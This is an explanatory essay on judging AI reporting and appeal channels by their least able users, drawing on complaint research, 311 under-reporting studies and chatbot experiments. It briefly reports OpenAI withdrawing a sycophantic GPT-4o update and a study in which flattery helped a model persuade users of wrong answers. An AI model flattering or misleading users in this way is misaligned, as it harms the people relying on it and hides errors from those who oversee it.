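# Judging AI reporting and appeal channels by their least able users

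## What does it mean to judge a channel by its least able users?

Organisations that deploy AI systems often give people some way to report a mistake, appeal a decision or have a record corrected. A channel is any such route, from a thumbs-down icon under a chatbot's answer to a formal appeal against a refused loan. To use a channel successfully, a person has to notice that something is wrong, find out where to report it, and make the case well enough that somebody fixes it. Some people are much better placed to do this than others.

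An operator (the organisation that runs the system) therefore has to decide whose experience counts when it asks whether its channel works. It can average the results for everyone the system's errors harm, or it can judge the channel by what happens to the least able users, the people with the lowest chance of getting an error put right. Economists and philosophers call the second standard maximin, because it favours the option with the largest minimum. The choice matters because the two standards can rank the same two designs in opposite order.

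### Four kinds of channel

Feedback buttons take the least effort to use. The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), an attachment to the state's policy on responsible AI use, describes a typical design. Users give the system's output a thumbs up or down, and a thumbs down opens a short menu (wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear, other) with optional space for a description, a screenshot and an email address. A human should review the feedback. For higher-risk uses, users must also be able to take the problem to a person who will respond.

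Flaw and incident reports take more work. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. An incident is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. The paper compares 12 reporting systems. One of them, OpenAI's "Report Content" form for its own systems, has six to nine compulsory fields, and the longest form has 53 fields.

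An appeal contests a decision about a particular person, as when a student asks the exam authority to review a grade. In 2020 school students in the United Kingdom protested against an algorithm that determined their exam grades, carrying signs that read "Your algorithm does not know me". *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) cites the episode as a case for AI systems that people can dispute. Some appeals are a legal right in the European Union, where Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest certain decisions made by solely automated means, as *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) explains.

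Requests to correct data challenge the input to a decision. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because the applicant's file lists a debt that she paid off years ago. Arguing about the model's reasoning will not help her much. She needs somebody to correct the file and run the application again. Lyons and colleagues cite earlier work by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano that also uses the word "appeal" for the remedy when a decision rests on faulty or incomplete data, so the boundary between appealing a decision and correcting a record is loose.

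### Why a complaint counts as oversight

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that the US Congress can keep control of government agencies without constantly inspecting them, because the people whom an agency treats badly will complain. They called oversight that relies on these complaints "fire alarms" and oversight by regular inspection "police patrols". Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe a fire alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that requires few or no resources from the person in charge. An AI operator's pre-release tests and internal monitoring are police patrols, and its reporting and appeal channels are fire alarms.

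Operators need user reports because their own tests miss problems. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, one of which contained a bug. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the software should have cleared the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it kept clearing it at every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug had got through human and automated code review, several layers of tests and the staff's own use of the product. At first, neither internal use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the users' problems. Anthropic credits the fixes to people who sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted reproducible examples online.

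An operator's engineers may be unable to examine a conversation in which an error occurred unless the user reports it. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier set of bugs, in which the company explains that its privacy controls limit engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback.

Reports still need interpretation, because users can be pleased with an answer that is wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations had generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI recognised the fault after release, from early usage and internal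 signals that included user feedback. But it had also trained the update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable.

Such cases help explain why standard-setters treat channels as part of evaluation and not merely as customer service. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that operators set up processes for reporting problems and appealing outcomes and build them into the system's evaluation metrics (the provision is reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3*). NIST's reason is that the people who develop and deploy the system may not see many of its impacts. Under the United Nations' criteria for grievance mechanisms, which the business and human rights organisation Shift summarises, a mechanism should likewise be a source of continuous learning.

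An operator that relies on alarms inherits the biases of the people who sound them. Cameron and Gordon give the example of students, who complain to a professor when a teaching assistant's grade is unexpectedly low and never when it is unexpectedly high. By the same logic, a benefits office would hear about wrongful refusals and seldom about overpayments. The most important distortion for the choice of standard is that some people with good reason to sound the alarm do not. The channel's design contributes to this. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that Congress can make access easier for specific groups and so enfranchise the interests it wants to help. The designer of an AI channel has the same power and uses it even without meaning to, for instance by publishing a form in only one language.

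### Detection, filing and success

Best and Andreasen (1977), in *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*, a survey of American households, divided the life of a consumer complaint into perceiving a problem, voicing it and getting it resolved. The same division fits AI channels, with a rate for each stage:

- The detection rate is the share of people harmed by an error who notice it.
- The filing rate is the share of people who have noticed an error and go on to report or appeal it.
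- The success rate is the share of people who have filed and get the error put right.

The correction rate is the product of these:

correction rate = detection rate × filing rate × success rate

Each rate is calculated only among people who completed the previous stage, so multiplying the rates gives the share of all harmed people who get a correction. The denominator includes people who never complained.

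Detecting an error requires more than knowing the outcome. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) describe three successive steps, which are "naming" (recognising that an experience has been injurious), "blaming" (holding somebody else responsible for it) and "claiming" (asking for a remedy). In their example, shipyard workers who installed insulation used to consider it normal to be breathless after a decade in the job. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once they stopped accepting this. An applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejects may likewise know about the rejection but believe it was fair. A better complaints form will not help that applicant, who has not detected the error.

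The operator controls much of what determines the three rates. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submissions described the steps of an appeal. The person has to learn that a decision was made and that they can challenge it, and they need some explanation of it. They also need a clear pathway to a review, and somebody has to carry it out. Notice and explanation mostly affect detection, the pathway affects filing, and the quality of the review affects success.

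### A worked example

In a hypothetical system, errors harm 1,000 people. Of these, 900 are able users, with a detection rate of 0.6, a filing rate of 0.5 and a success rate of 0.8. Their correction rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24%. The other 100 are the least able users, whose rates are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Their correction rate is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%, so only one of them gets a correction.

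Able users are 3 times as likely to notice the error, 5 times as likely to file once they have noticed it, and 1.6 times as likely to succeed once they have filed. These gaps multiply, so able users are 24 times as likely to succeed overall (3 × 5 × 1.6 = 24). A channel can therefore be almost closed to one group without an obvious failure at any one stage.

For the same reason, fixing only one stage may achieve little. If the reviewers in the example became perfectly even-handed, and the least able users' success rate rose from 0.5 to 0.8, their correction rate would rise from 1% to 1.6%. Best and Andreasen found a milder version of this pattern. Satisfaction with the outcome of a complaint did not vary significantly with a household's socioeconomic status. But multiplying the survey's figures for perceiving and voicing problems shows that the highest-status households complained in 98.9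 of every 1,000 purchases, and the lowest-status households in 60.7. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that reforms to the late stages of disputes, such as small claims courts, may for this reason mainly benefit people who have already made a claim.

The operator in the example would struggle to see any of this from the reports alone. It receives 272, of which 270 come from able users and 2 from the least able, and it corrects the error in 217 cases. It has therefore helped 21.7% of the 1,000 people harmed, but its success rate among the reports it receives is about 80%, which looks respectable.

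### Average-case, maximin and floor rules

Suppose the operator can afford one of two redesigns, also invented. Redesign X shortens the online form for people who already use it, which raises the able group's filing rate from 0.5 to 0.6 but doesn't help the least able users. Redesign Y adds plain-language notices and a telephone helper, which raises the least able group's three rates to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 and leaves the able group's rates unchanged.

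| Design | Able users (90%) | Least able users (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 24% | 1% | 21.7% |
| Redesign X | 28.8% | 1% | 26.0% |
| Redesign Y | 24% | 9.6% | 22.6% |

Average-case evaluation scores a channel by its correction rate across all affected people, weighting each group by its size. X scores higher on this standard, at 26.0% to Y's 22.6%. Maximin evaluation uses only the correction rate of the group with the lowest rate, which is 9.6% for Y and 1% for X.

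Both verdicts follow correctly from the same numbers. For every 1,000 people harmed, X produces about 43 extra corrections and Y about 9, which is a strong reason to choose X if the aim is to correct more errors. But all of X's extra corrections go to people who already had roughly a one in four chance of getting one, while Y's go to people who had a one in a hundred chance. The disagreement also depends on the size of the least able group, because at these rates Y would come out ahead even on average-case evaluation if the least able made up more than about 36% of those harmed.

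An operator may hesitate to use maximin because it scores X no higher than the current design, since the lowest group has not moved, and ranks any gain for that group, however small, above any gain for the majority, however large. A floor rule avoids this. It requires a minimum correction rate for every group and, among the designs that meet the minimum, chooses the one with the best average. With a floor of 5%, X fails and Y passes, so the operator should build Y. With a floor of 1%, both designs pass and X wins on its average. With a floor of 10%, neither passes, and the operator has to find a better design or admit that it cannot meet its own standard. The choice of design therefore depends heavily on where the floor is set, which the rule itself does not determine.

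NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook that accompanies its framework, recommends looking beyond measures that average across test cases, but it doesn't adopt either alternative. It recommends also examining pockets of failure with potentially significant consequences, and it suggests that organisations evaluate how well their feedback processes take in input from diverse groups.

### Who the least able users are

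"Least able" describes a person's position relative to a particular system, not their intelligence or general competence. Longpre and colleagues report that even experienced AI researchers find it difficult to work out where to submit a flaw, so someone can be excellent at finding flaws and still struggle to report them. Best and Andreasen found that people were about twice as likely to complain about a faulty appliance repair as about faulty medical or legal work, and suggested deference to professionals as a reason. The same customer may be able to challenge a repair shop but much less able to challenge a doctor.

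A person's ability to use a channel can also change over their life. A lawyer who would normally dispute a wrong hospital bill in an afternoon may let it go during chemotherapy. An engineer who has just moved abroad may not be able to read the notice that explains how to appeal. A parent facing eviction may see that the benefits system has the family's income wrong but put off the form until the deadline has passed. *Guiding Principle 31* of the United Nations' principles on business and human rights fits these cases because it focuses on obstacles. Under this principle, a grievance mechanism should be known to all the groups it is meant for and offer adequate assistance to those who face particular barriers to access.

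A maximin score depends on how the evaluator divides users into groups. Suppose that 50 of the 100 least able users in the example can read the language of the form, and that the single correction went to one of them. The lowest correction rate is 1% if all 100 are treated as one group, but zero if the 50 who cannot read the language are treated as a separate group.

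## Who files complaints and who stays silent?

If a group of users files few complaints, the operator can't tell from that alone whether the system rarely harms them or they rarely complain. The number of complaints per person depends on how often errors harm people in the group, how often they notice the errors, and how often they then complain. Suppose errors harm 10% of one group and 20% of those harmed complain, while errors harm 40% of another group and 5% of those harmed complain. Both groups file 20 complaints per 1,000 members. An operator that uses complaints to measure errors will conclude that the system serves both groups equally well, although it harms the second group four times as often.

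Real complaint data can mislead in the same way. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study, Raval (2018) looked at complaints about Ideal Financial, which bought the details of payday loan applicants and charged them without providing any service. Residents of majority-Black zip codes complained about Ideal 82% more often per head than the national average, which makes them look unusually willing to complain. But the company had also defrauded them 162% more often, so they sent about 30% fewer complaints per victim than the country as a whole.

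A study of who stays silent therefore needs to measure harm without comparing complaint totals. Researchers have found several ways to do this, and much of the disagreement between their results comes from which one they used.

### When somebody has a list of the victims

Ideal was one of nine fraud cases in which Raval could obtain the company's own customer database, which included victims who never complained to anyone. The complaints came from Consumer Sentinel, which pools reports to government agencies and to private bodies such as the Better Business Bureaus. The cases varied widely. One company had over 12 million victims, who lost less than $100 each and filed 0.35 complaints per 1,000 victims. Another sold worthless business opportunities to 1,801 people, who lost about $2,800 each and filed 144 complaints per 1,000.

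Raval had addresses but no personal details, so the analysis compares zip codes. For each characteristic of a zip code, a regression estimates how strongly it predicts the victim rate (with a coefficient βV) and how strongly it predicts the complaint rate (βC). A characteristic that moves both rates equally has no bearing on people's willingness to complain. Otherwise, as the characteristic goes from 0 to 100%, complaints per victim change by this factor:

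change in complaints per victim = exp(βC − βV)

Residents of an all-Black zip code would file 61% fewer complaints per victim than residents of an otherwise similar zip code with no Black residents. The same comparison for Hispanic residents gives a 43% drop. Income had a smaller effect, with a doubling of an area's median income raising complaints per victim by 31%, and the effect of college education was too small to distinguish from zero. When the nine cases were analyzed separately, the drop was statistically significant in six for the Black share of residents and in five for the Hispanic share.

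These findings compare places. In a zip code that is 60% Black, the silent victims could be mostly Black residents or mostly their white neighbours, or everybody could complain less because of something about the area that the regression leaves out. Ethnicity probably has something to do with it, because a similar pattern turned up in such different frauds. But we can't tell from the 61% how much less often a Black victim complains than a white victim in the same zip code. The database also misses people who complained only to the company.

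Raval proposes to correct for the silence by weighting each zip code's complaints by its predicted number of victims per complaint, scaled so that the median zip code has a weight of 1. Majority-Black zip codes typically get a weight of about 2. In the raw fraud complaints for 2015, areas where almost everyone is Black complained 30 to 40% more per head than areas with no Black residents. After weighting, their implied rate of victimisation is about 3.5 times as high as in areas with no Black residents. Areas where almost everyone is Hispanic sent about half as many complaints as areas with no Hispanic residents, but after weighting they have a slightly higher implied rate of victimisation.

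An AI operator could use such weights to decide which errors to investigate first. But the weights assume that people's readiness to complain in nine particular frauds carries over to all others. They also correct only the operator's statistics and don't get refunds for the people who stayed silent. If a group sends no complaints at all, its weighted count is still zero.

Researchers can also find victims who haven't come forward by reviewing hospital records. In New Zealand, trained reviewers read 6,579 records of patients discharged from public hospitals in 1998 and found 850 cases in which medical care had injured the patient. They judged 210 of these eligible for compensation under the national no-fault scheme. In *Claiming behaviour in a no-fault system of medical injury*, Bismark, Brennan and colleagues (2006) matched the records to the scheme's claims and found that only 6 of the 210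 patients, or 2.9%, had claimed. On the insurer's more generous view of eligibility, the figure was 4.8%. Both figures are probably a little low, because the scheme handled falls in hospital as ordinary accidents and patients filed unusually few claims that year.

After adjusting for injury severity and eligibility, patients aged 65 or over had about a fifth of the odds of claiming that younger adults had. Patients from the most deprived areas had about a third of the odds of those from the least deprived areas. Compared with patients who were neither Māori nor Pacific, Māori patients had about half the odds and Pacific patients about a quarter. When Bismark and colleagues looked only at injuries that qualified for compensation, the difference for Māori patients was no longer statistically significant, but the differences for elderly patients, Pacific patients and patients from the most deprived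 areas remained.

New Zealand had already removed the obstacles that people usually blame for low claim rates. Patients didn't have to prove negligence and few used a lawyer, yet they claimed about as rarely as injured patients sued in New York, Utah and Colorado. Bismark and colleagues first suggest that many patients didn't know their care had injured them, since a sick person can't easily tell an injury from the course of the illness. In terms of the correction rate, the scheme had made filing easier for people who may never have got past detection.

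Some of the patients may also have had little reason to claim. The scheme mainly replaces lost earnings, so a retired patient stood to gain much less than a working one. The groups that complain least are therefore not necessarily the least able users, because they may have sensibly decided that complaining wasn't worth the effort.

### Do people lack information or trust?

Victims who stay silent may not know that somebody has wronged them, or may not know where to report it. Or they may know both but expect nothing good to come of complaining. An operator needs to know which reason applies, because a clearer notice might help people who lack information but would do little for those who don't trust the process.

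Raval tested the two explanations by comparing small losses with large ones. Somebody who paid $2,000 for a business opportunity that never arrived will almost certainly notice, and has good reason to find out where to complain. If ignorance explained the gap, it should shrink when losses are large. For Black residents it grew. Complaints per victim fell by 52% as the Black share of residents rose in the five cases with losses of roughly $30 to $110, and by 80% in the three cases with losses above $2,000. For Hispanic residents the fall was 76% in the small cases and 47% in the large ones. Raval finds no support here for explanations based on information. That seems right for Black residents, but information could still explain part of the gap for Hispanic residents. The test is also fairly rough, since the expensive frauds attracted different kinds of customer from the cheap ones.

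Distrust of government in particular doesn't seem to be the cause. In the US General Social Survey, Black and Hispanic respondents were slightly more likely than white respondents to trust government administrators (26% and 31%, against 24%). If people were avoiding the government, the gap should also be smaller for complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, which are private, but the results were mixed. Complaints to government fell by 82% with the Black share, and complaints to the bureaus fell by 51%. With the Hispanic share, they fell by 58% and 71%. In the Ideal case, where the two kinds of complaint were about equally common, Raval could not rule out that the gaps were the same.

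The remaining explanation is trust in people generally. In the survey, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. Somebody who feels shut out of society may see little point in helping an agency to police it. But the argument relies mostly on ruling out other explanations. Raval had no measure of how trusting the actual victims were, and calls the evidence limited.

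In areas where 10% of residents were born abroad, Raval found that complaints per victim fell by 57% as the Hispanic share rose from 0 to 100%. In areas where half were born abroad, they rose by 52%. If a language barrier or fear of immigration enforcement kept Hispanic victims from complaining, complaints should have fallen more in the areas with more immigrants. The estimates are imprecise, partly because heavily Hispanic areas tend to have many immigrants, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

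Research on hospitals puts more weight on lack of information. According to *Learning from complaints in healthcare*, a review of academic and policy evidence, many aggrieved patients don't complain because they don't know their rights or where to go, or because they expect the complaints process to go badly. The review also mentions illiteracy, the burden of being ill and a sense of powerlessness. *If They Help Us, We Can Help Them*, a study of communication with First Nations patients in a northern Australian hospital, cites evidence that Māori and the First Nations peoples of Canada are reluctant to complain partly because they fear reprisals from staff. Patients have more reason for this fear than fraud victims, who never have to deal with the company again, because they may be back on the same ward next month. People who depend on an AI system's operator for their benefits or job are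 more like the patients.

Low expectations can also be accurate. In the British survey *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care*, 63% of people who had complained felt that the health service had handled their complaint badly. A patient who hears this from friends and decides not to complain may be right about the odds. Whether people complain therefore depends partly on how often complaints succeed, or at least on how often people think they do, so an operator that corrects more errors may also receive more reports.

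Raval concludes from the American evidence that advertising a complaints service might raise the number of complaints from everyone without closing the gap between areas. In Raval's view, closing it would take outreach, probably with local organisations, to persuade people that their complaints are wanted and will help their community.

### When nobody has a list

Most organisations have no list of victims. Many North American cities face this problem with their 311 systems, the phone lines and apps residents use to report potholes, broken heating and other non-emergency issues. The city relies on residents to tell it about a fallen tree, so it has no independent record to check their reports against.

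Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, get around this problem using only the reports themselves. Several people often report the same tree, and cities keep a record of the duplicates. Liu and colleagues assume that once a tree is down, reports about it arrive at random but at a steady average rate of λ per day (a Poisson process). Estimating λ therefore also gives the average time a tree lies in the street before anyone reports it, which is 1/λ days.

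The city can't estimate λ by dividing the number of reports by the number of days that the tree was down, because it doesn't know when the tree fell. The estimate would also be biased, because trees that nobody reports never enter the data. Every tree in the data therefore has at least one report, however slow the neighbourhood, and counting that report makes slow neighbourhoods look faster than they are.

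Starting the count just after the first report solves both problems. The first report establishes that the tree is down and supplies a date. A Poisson process has no memory, so further reports should arrive at the same rate λ as before. And the number of further reports can be zero, so a tree that nobody reports again now counts as evidence of slow reporting. The count stops when the city inspects the tree or starts work on it, or after a fixed maximum, which was 100 days in the main analysis. The simplest estimate is then:

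λ = further reports ÷ days observed after the first report

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have ten reported trees, and the city observes each tree for ten days after its first report, for a total of 100 days per neighbourhood. In one neighbourhood 20 further reports arrive, so λ is 0.2 and the average wait for a first report is 5 days. In the other only 5 arrive, so λ is 0.05 and the average wait is 20 days. The first neighbourhood reports four times as fast. If the city had included the ten first reports in each total, it would have compared 30 with 15 and concluded that the first neighbourhood was only twice as fast.

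In the same model, slower reporting means that more fallen trees are never reported, because they are cleared first. The chance that a tree gets no report within T days is exp(−λT). If neighbours clear every fallen tree after ten days, the faster neighbourhood in the example will fail to report about 14% of its trees and the slower one about 61%.

The city should choose carefully when to stop counting. If it always stopped just before the second report, it would count no reports after the first anywhere. Liu and colleagues prove that the stopping time may depend on the reports received so far, as when an agency hurries to a tree many people have reported, but must not otherwise depend on the reporting rate.

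Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version of the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, accounting for each tree's condition and the risk it posed. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average wait before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to spot, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Reporting rates differed between neighbourhoods by as much as a factor of three. Areas with more white residents, more graduates and higher incomes reported faster, though each of these made only a modest difference. For example, a one standard deviation increase in the white share went with a 5.8% higher reporting rate. In Chicago, they again found large differences between neighbourhoods. Areas with a larger Black population reported more slowly there too, but some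 other demographic patterns differed from New York's.

Liu and colleagues had an unusual chance to check the method when Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York in August 2020, because the city knew roughly when the trees had fallen. Residents sent 15,266 requests about trees in a day, compared with the usual 200 or so. When the researchers sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between predicted and actual delays was 0.88. For individual incidents it was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing groups than at predicting when somebody will report a particular tree.

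The method needs several people to come across the same problem and report it independently, which works for trees and potholes. Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat, because the only people who could report them are likely to talk to each other.

Inspections that don't depend on complaints can supply the missing measure of actual conditions. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million New York reports with about a million government inspections of streets, parks, rats, food businesses and shops, leaving out inspections that a complaint had triggered. They found that richer neighbourhoods reported more for the same conditions. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used the locations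 of flood reports to infer unreported floods. Floods cluster, so a street with no reports in the middle of a flooded area has probably flooded too. They estimated higher reporting rates where more residents were white or more homes were owner-occupied.

*Bias in smart city governance* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2021) compared complaints about streets in Kansas City with the city's ratings of nearly 30,000 stretches of road. It assumed that complaints should rise in proportion to the damage, so that a street scoring 48 out of 100 should attract about 1.6 times as many as one scoring 68. In the neighbourhoods that complained less than expected, 55% of residents were Black and the median income was about $36,000, compared with 11% and $77,000 in those that complained more. In a survey, residents of the neighbourhoods that complained less also rated street maintenance lower (2.15 out of 5, against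 2.91), which suggests that they were not simply content with worse roads.

### Why the studies disagree

Some studies find a smaller gap, no gap or the opposite one. The simplest reason is that they don't adjust for how many people in each group were harmed. If researchers count complaints per resident, as in the Ideal example, a group that suffers more harm will seem to complain more readily. Raval makes this objection to several earlier studies, including 2013 work by Ayres and colleagues on complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees banks and lenders. Raval suggests that the CFPB could compare the zip codes of people who complain with those of everyone who uses financial services. This would be an improvement, but if lenders mistreat some groups more than others, the comparison would still confuse harm with readiness to complain.

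The reversal in Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, is harder to explain away. They studied 1.6 million complaints about heating and hot water in New York. Nobody knows which silent buildings were cold, so they fitted a latent-variable model, which estimates something unobserved (here, whether the heating failed) from things that researchers can observe. The model uses a building's age, depth and other physical features to estimate the chance that its heating fails. It uses the make-up of the neighbourhood to estimate the chance p that a household in a cold building will call. In a building with u flats, the chance of at least one call is:

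1 − (1 − p)^u

If the household in each flat has an 8% chance of calling, independently of the others, the chance that somebody calls is about 22% in a building with three flats and over 98% in one with fifty.

Residents reported less in areas with more elderly people, more children and more speakers of Asian languages who had limited English, which broadly fits the other evidence. In one Staten Island neighbourhood, residents of three buildings that house only elderly people, with 265 flats in total, made 12 calls in eight winters. But residents reported more in areas with a larger Black population, and this was the strongest demographic effect.

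Boxer and colleagues are cautious about this result because Black New Yorkers tend to live in areas with large buildings, where somebody nearly always calls. Another reason for caution is that the model assumes the neighbourhood affects only whether people call, not whether the heating fails. If landlords in heavily Black areas neglect their boilers more than the age and shape of the buildings would suggest, the extra breakdowns will appear in the model as greater willingness to complain.

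Still, the result may be partly real. Boxer and colleagues also compared buildings of similar size that had been without heating for a similar number of days, including only those with at least one call. A larger Black population was again associated with more calls per flat. This comparison accounts for how long the heating was off, but not for how cold the flats became.

The same people may well complain about some things and not others. In Kansas City, poorer neighbourhoods devoted a smaller share of their complaints to streets and a larger share to property conditions, such as dangerous buildings. Kontokosta and Hong think that residents with serious problems save their complaints for those. A family without heating in January has an urgent reason to call and a fairly obvious person to blame, but the same family might ignore a pothole or a $30 charge on a bank statement. If so, the Black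 residents in Boxer and colleagues' study and those in Raval's need not differ much in their general readiness to complain.

The results also depend on whether a study counts harm that people haven't noticed. The New Zealand reviewers found injuries in the records whether or not the patient knew about them, while surveys can count only the injuries that people report. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* describes a survey in Tromsø, Norway, in which neither age nor education predicted who complained about an adverse event. Women were more likely than men to complain in writing (14% against 7%). The Norwegian and New Zealand findings could both be right if older and poorer patients complain as readily as anyone once they know about an injury, but are less likely to find out.

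The British survey suggests that this is not a complete explanation. It too covered only harm that people had noticed, and 17% of those people had made a formal complaint. People aged 65 or over were less likely than younger people to take formal action, and graduates were more likely to, so the groups there also differed in filing. Some of the conflict may come from differences between the countries' health services and in what each study counted, since a written complaint in Norway differs from a compensation claim in New Zealand.

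| Study | Measure of harm | Includes unnoticed harm? | Who complains less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raval | Companies' customer lists | Yes | Heavily Black and Hispanic areas |
| Bismark and colleagues | Hospital records | Yes | Elderly, deprived, Māori and Pacific patients |
| Liu and colleagues, New York | Repeat reports of one incident | Yes | Areas with lower incomes and fewer white residents or graduates |
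| Kontokosta and Hong | Road ratings | Yes | Poorer areas with more minority residents, about streets |
| Boxer and colleagues | Model of heating failures | Yes | Areas with more elderly people, children or limited speakers of English from Asian-language households |
| *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care* | Patients' own accounts | No | Older people and non-graduates |
| *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* | Patients' own accounts | No | Men, in writing; no difference by age or education |

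Complaints about private harms vary most consistently with age, with Tromsø as the exception. Findings on ethnicity and income vary more with the problem and the place. Boxer and colleagues warn policymakers against applying their results to other cities, or even to other kinds of complaint in New York.

### What carries over to AI

An AI operator therefore shouldn't apply these percentages to its own users. Raval's 61% figure is for American frauds, and it doesn't show that Black users of a chatbot send 61% fewer reports per error. The methods carry over better, but which ones an operator can use depends on who can see the error.

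Some AI errors are like fallen trees in that many people may run into the same one and report it separately. If a city's chatbot gives everybody the wrong deadline for a parking appeal, for example, the operator can estimate reporting rates from the duplicate reports. Liu and colleagues suggest using their method for software bugs. The method would not work for an applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejects, since nobody else sees that rejection.

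When an operator has traced a fault, it may be able to compare the users who were affected with those who complained, as Raval did. Anthropic, for example, found that one of the Claude Code bugs affected sessions that users had left idle for more than an hour. If a company's logs identify the sessions that met such a condition, it has something close to a list of victims. This only works for faults the operator has already found, and it may have to work with coarse information about who its users are, as Raval did with zip codes.

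The New Zealand study is the closest parallel for errors that the victim can't see, such as a hiring model's wrongful rejection. Its reviewers could find the injuries because they examined a random sample of records instead of waiting for patients to come forward. An operator could likewise have people check a random sample of its system's decisions. A user survey would be cheaper, but it would miss everyone who hadn't noticed the error, and they may well include many of the least able users.

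Raval could set aside lack of information as a cause of silence because people who lose $2,000 know they have lost it. People harmed by an AI system often have no such visible loss, so lack of information may matter much more for them than it did for the fraud victims. If so, earning their trust would not be enough to make them complain, because they would not know they had anything to complain about.

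## Can the people who meet AI errors spot and report them?

People often discover an AI system's mistake only through evidence from outside the system. A driver who follows a chatbot's directions to a closed bridge finds out when she arrives, but someone who follows its mistaken pension advice may not find out for twenty years, if ever. Experiments with chatbots suggest that this outside evidence matters a great deal, because users detect fairly few mistakes from the conversation alone.

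### Noticing a chatbot's mistakes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always defended the right answer with one group, always defended the wrong answer with a second, and did each half the time with a third. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants had come to rely on the model.

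Participants who saw the correct answer after every conversation followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. When participants didn't see the answers, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time, and the helpful one did no better, at 38%. People mostly began by trusting the model and stopped only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. If that holds outside the laboratory, sycophancy like that of the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew may make a model's errors harder to notice.

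The 48% figure measures the detection rate only indirectly, because a participant might suspect that the model is unreliable and still think it is right about this particular question. In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was also about the question the participant had felt least sure of, which probably made persuasion easier. But in one respect detection was easier than in real life, because a chatbot that is wrong every time gives its users many more chances to catch it than one that is wrong occasionally.

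People also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones when they asked chatbots for medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, they named at least one relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

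In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, participants left important symptoms out of their first message. The models nevertheless mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of all conversations, so participants must have left the right suggestion out of their final answer about half the time they received one. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have given them about 34%, so their own judgement added very little.

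Some errors are impossible to see from inside a single conversation. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The first received correct advice to seek emergency care, and the second received advice to lie down in a dark room. To recognise the mistake, the second participant would have needed to see the first one's conversation or already know the answer. A few participants did steer the conversation away from a mistake, and one seems to have held back a detail to test the model's suggestions. But another went along with the model because it "seemed pretty confident".

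Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but this doesn't by itself help users recognise the ones that remain, and it might even make users less watchful.

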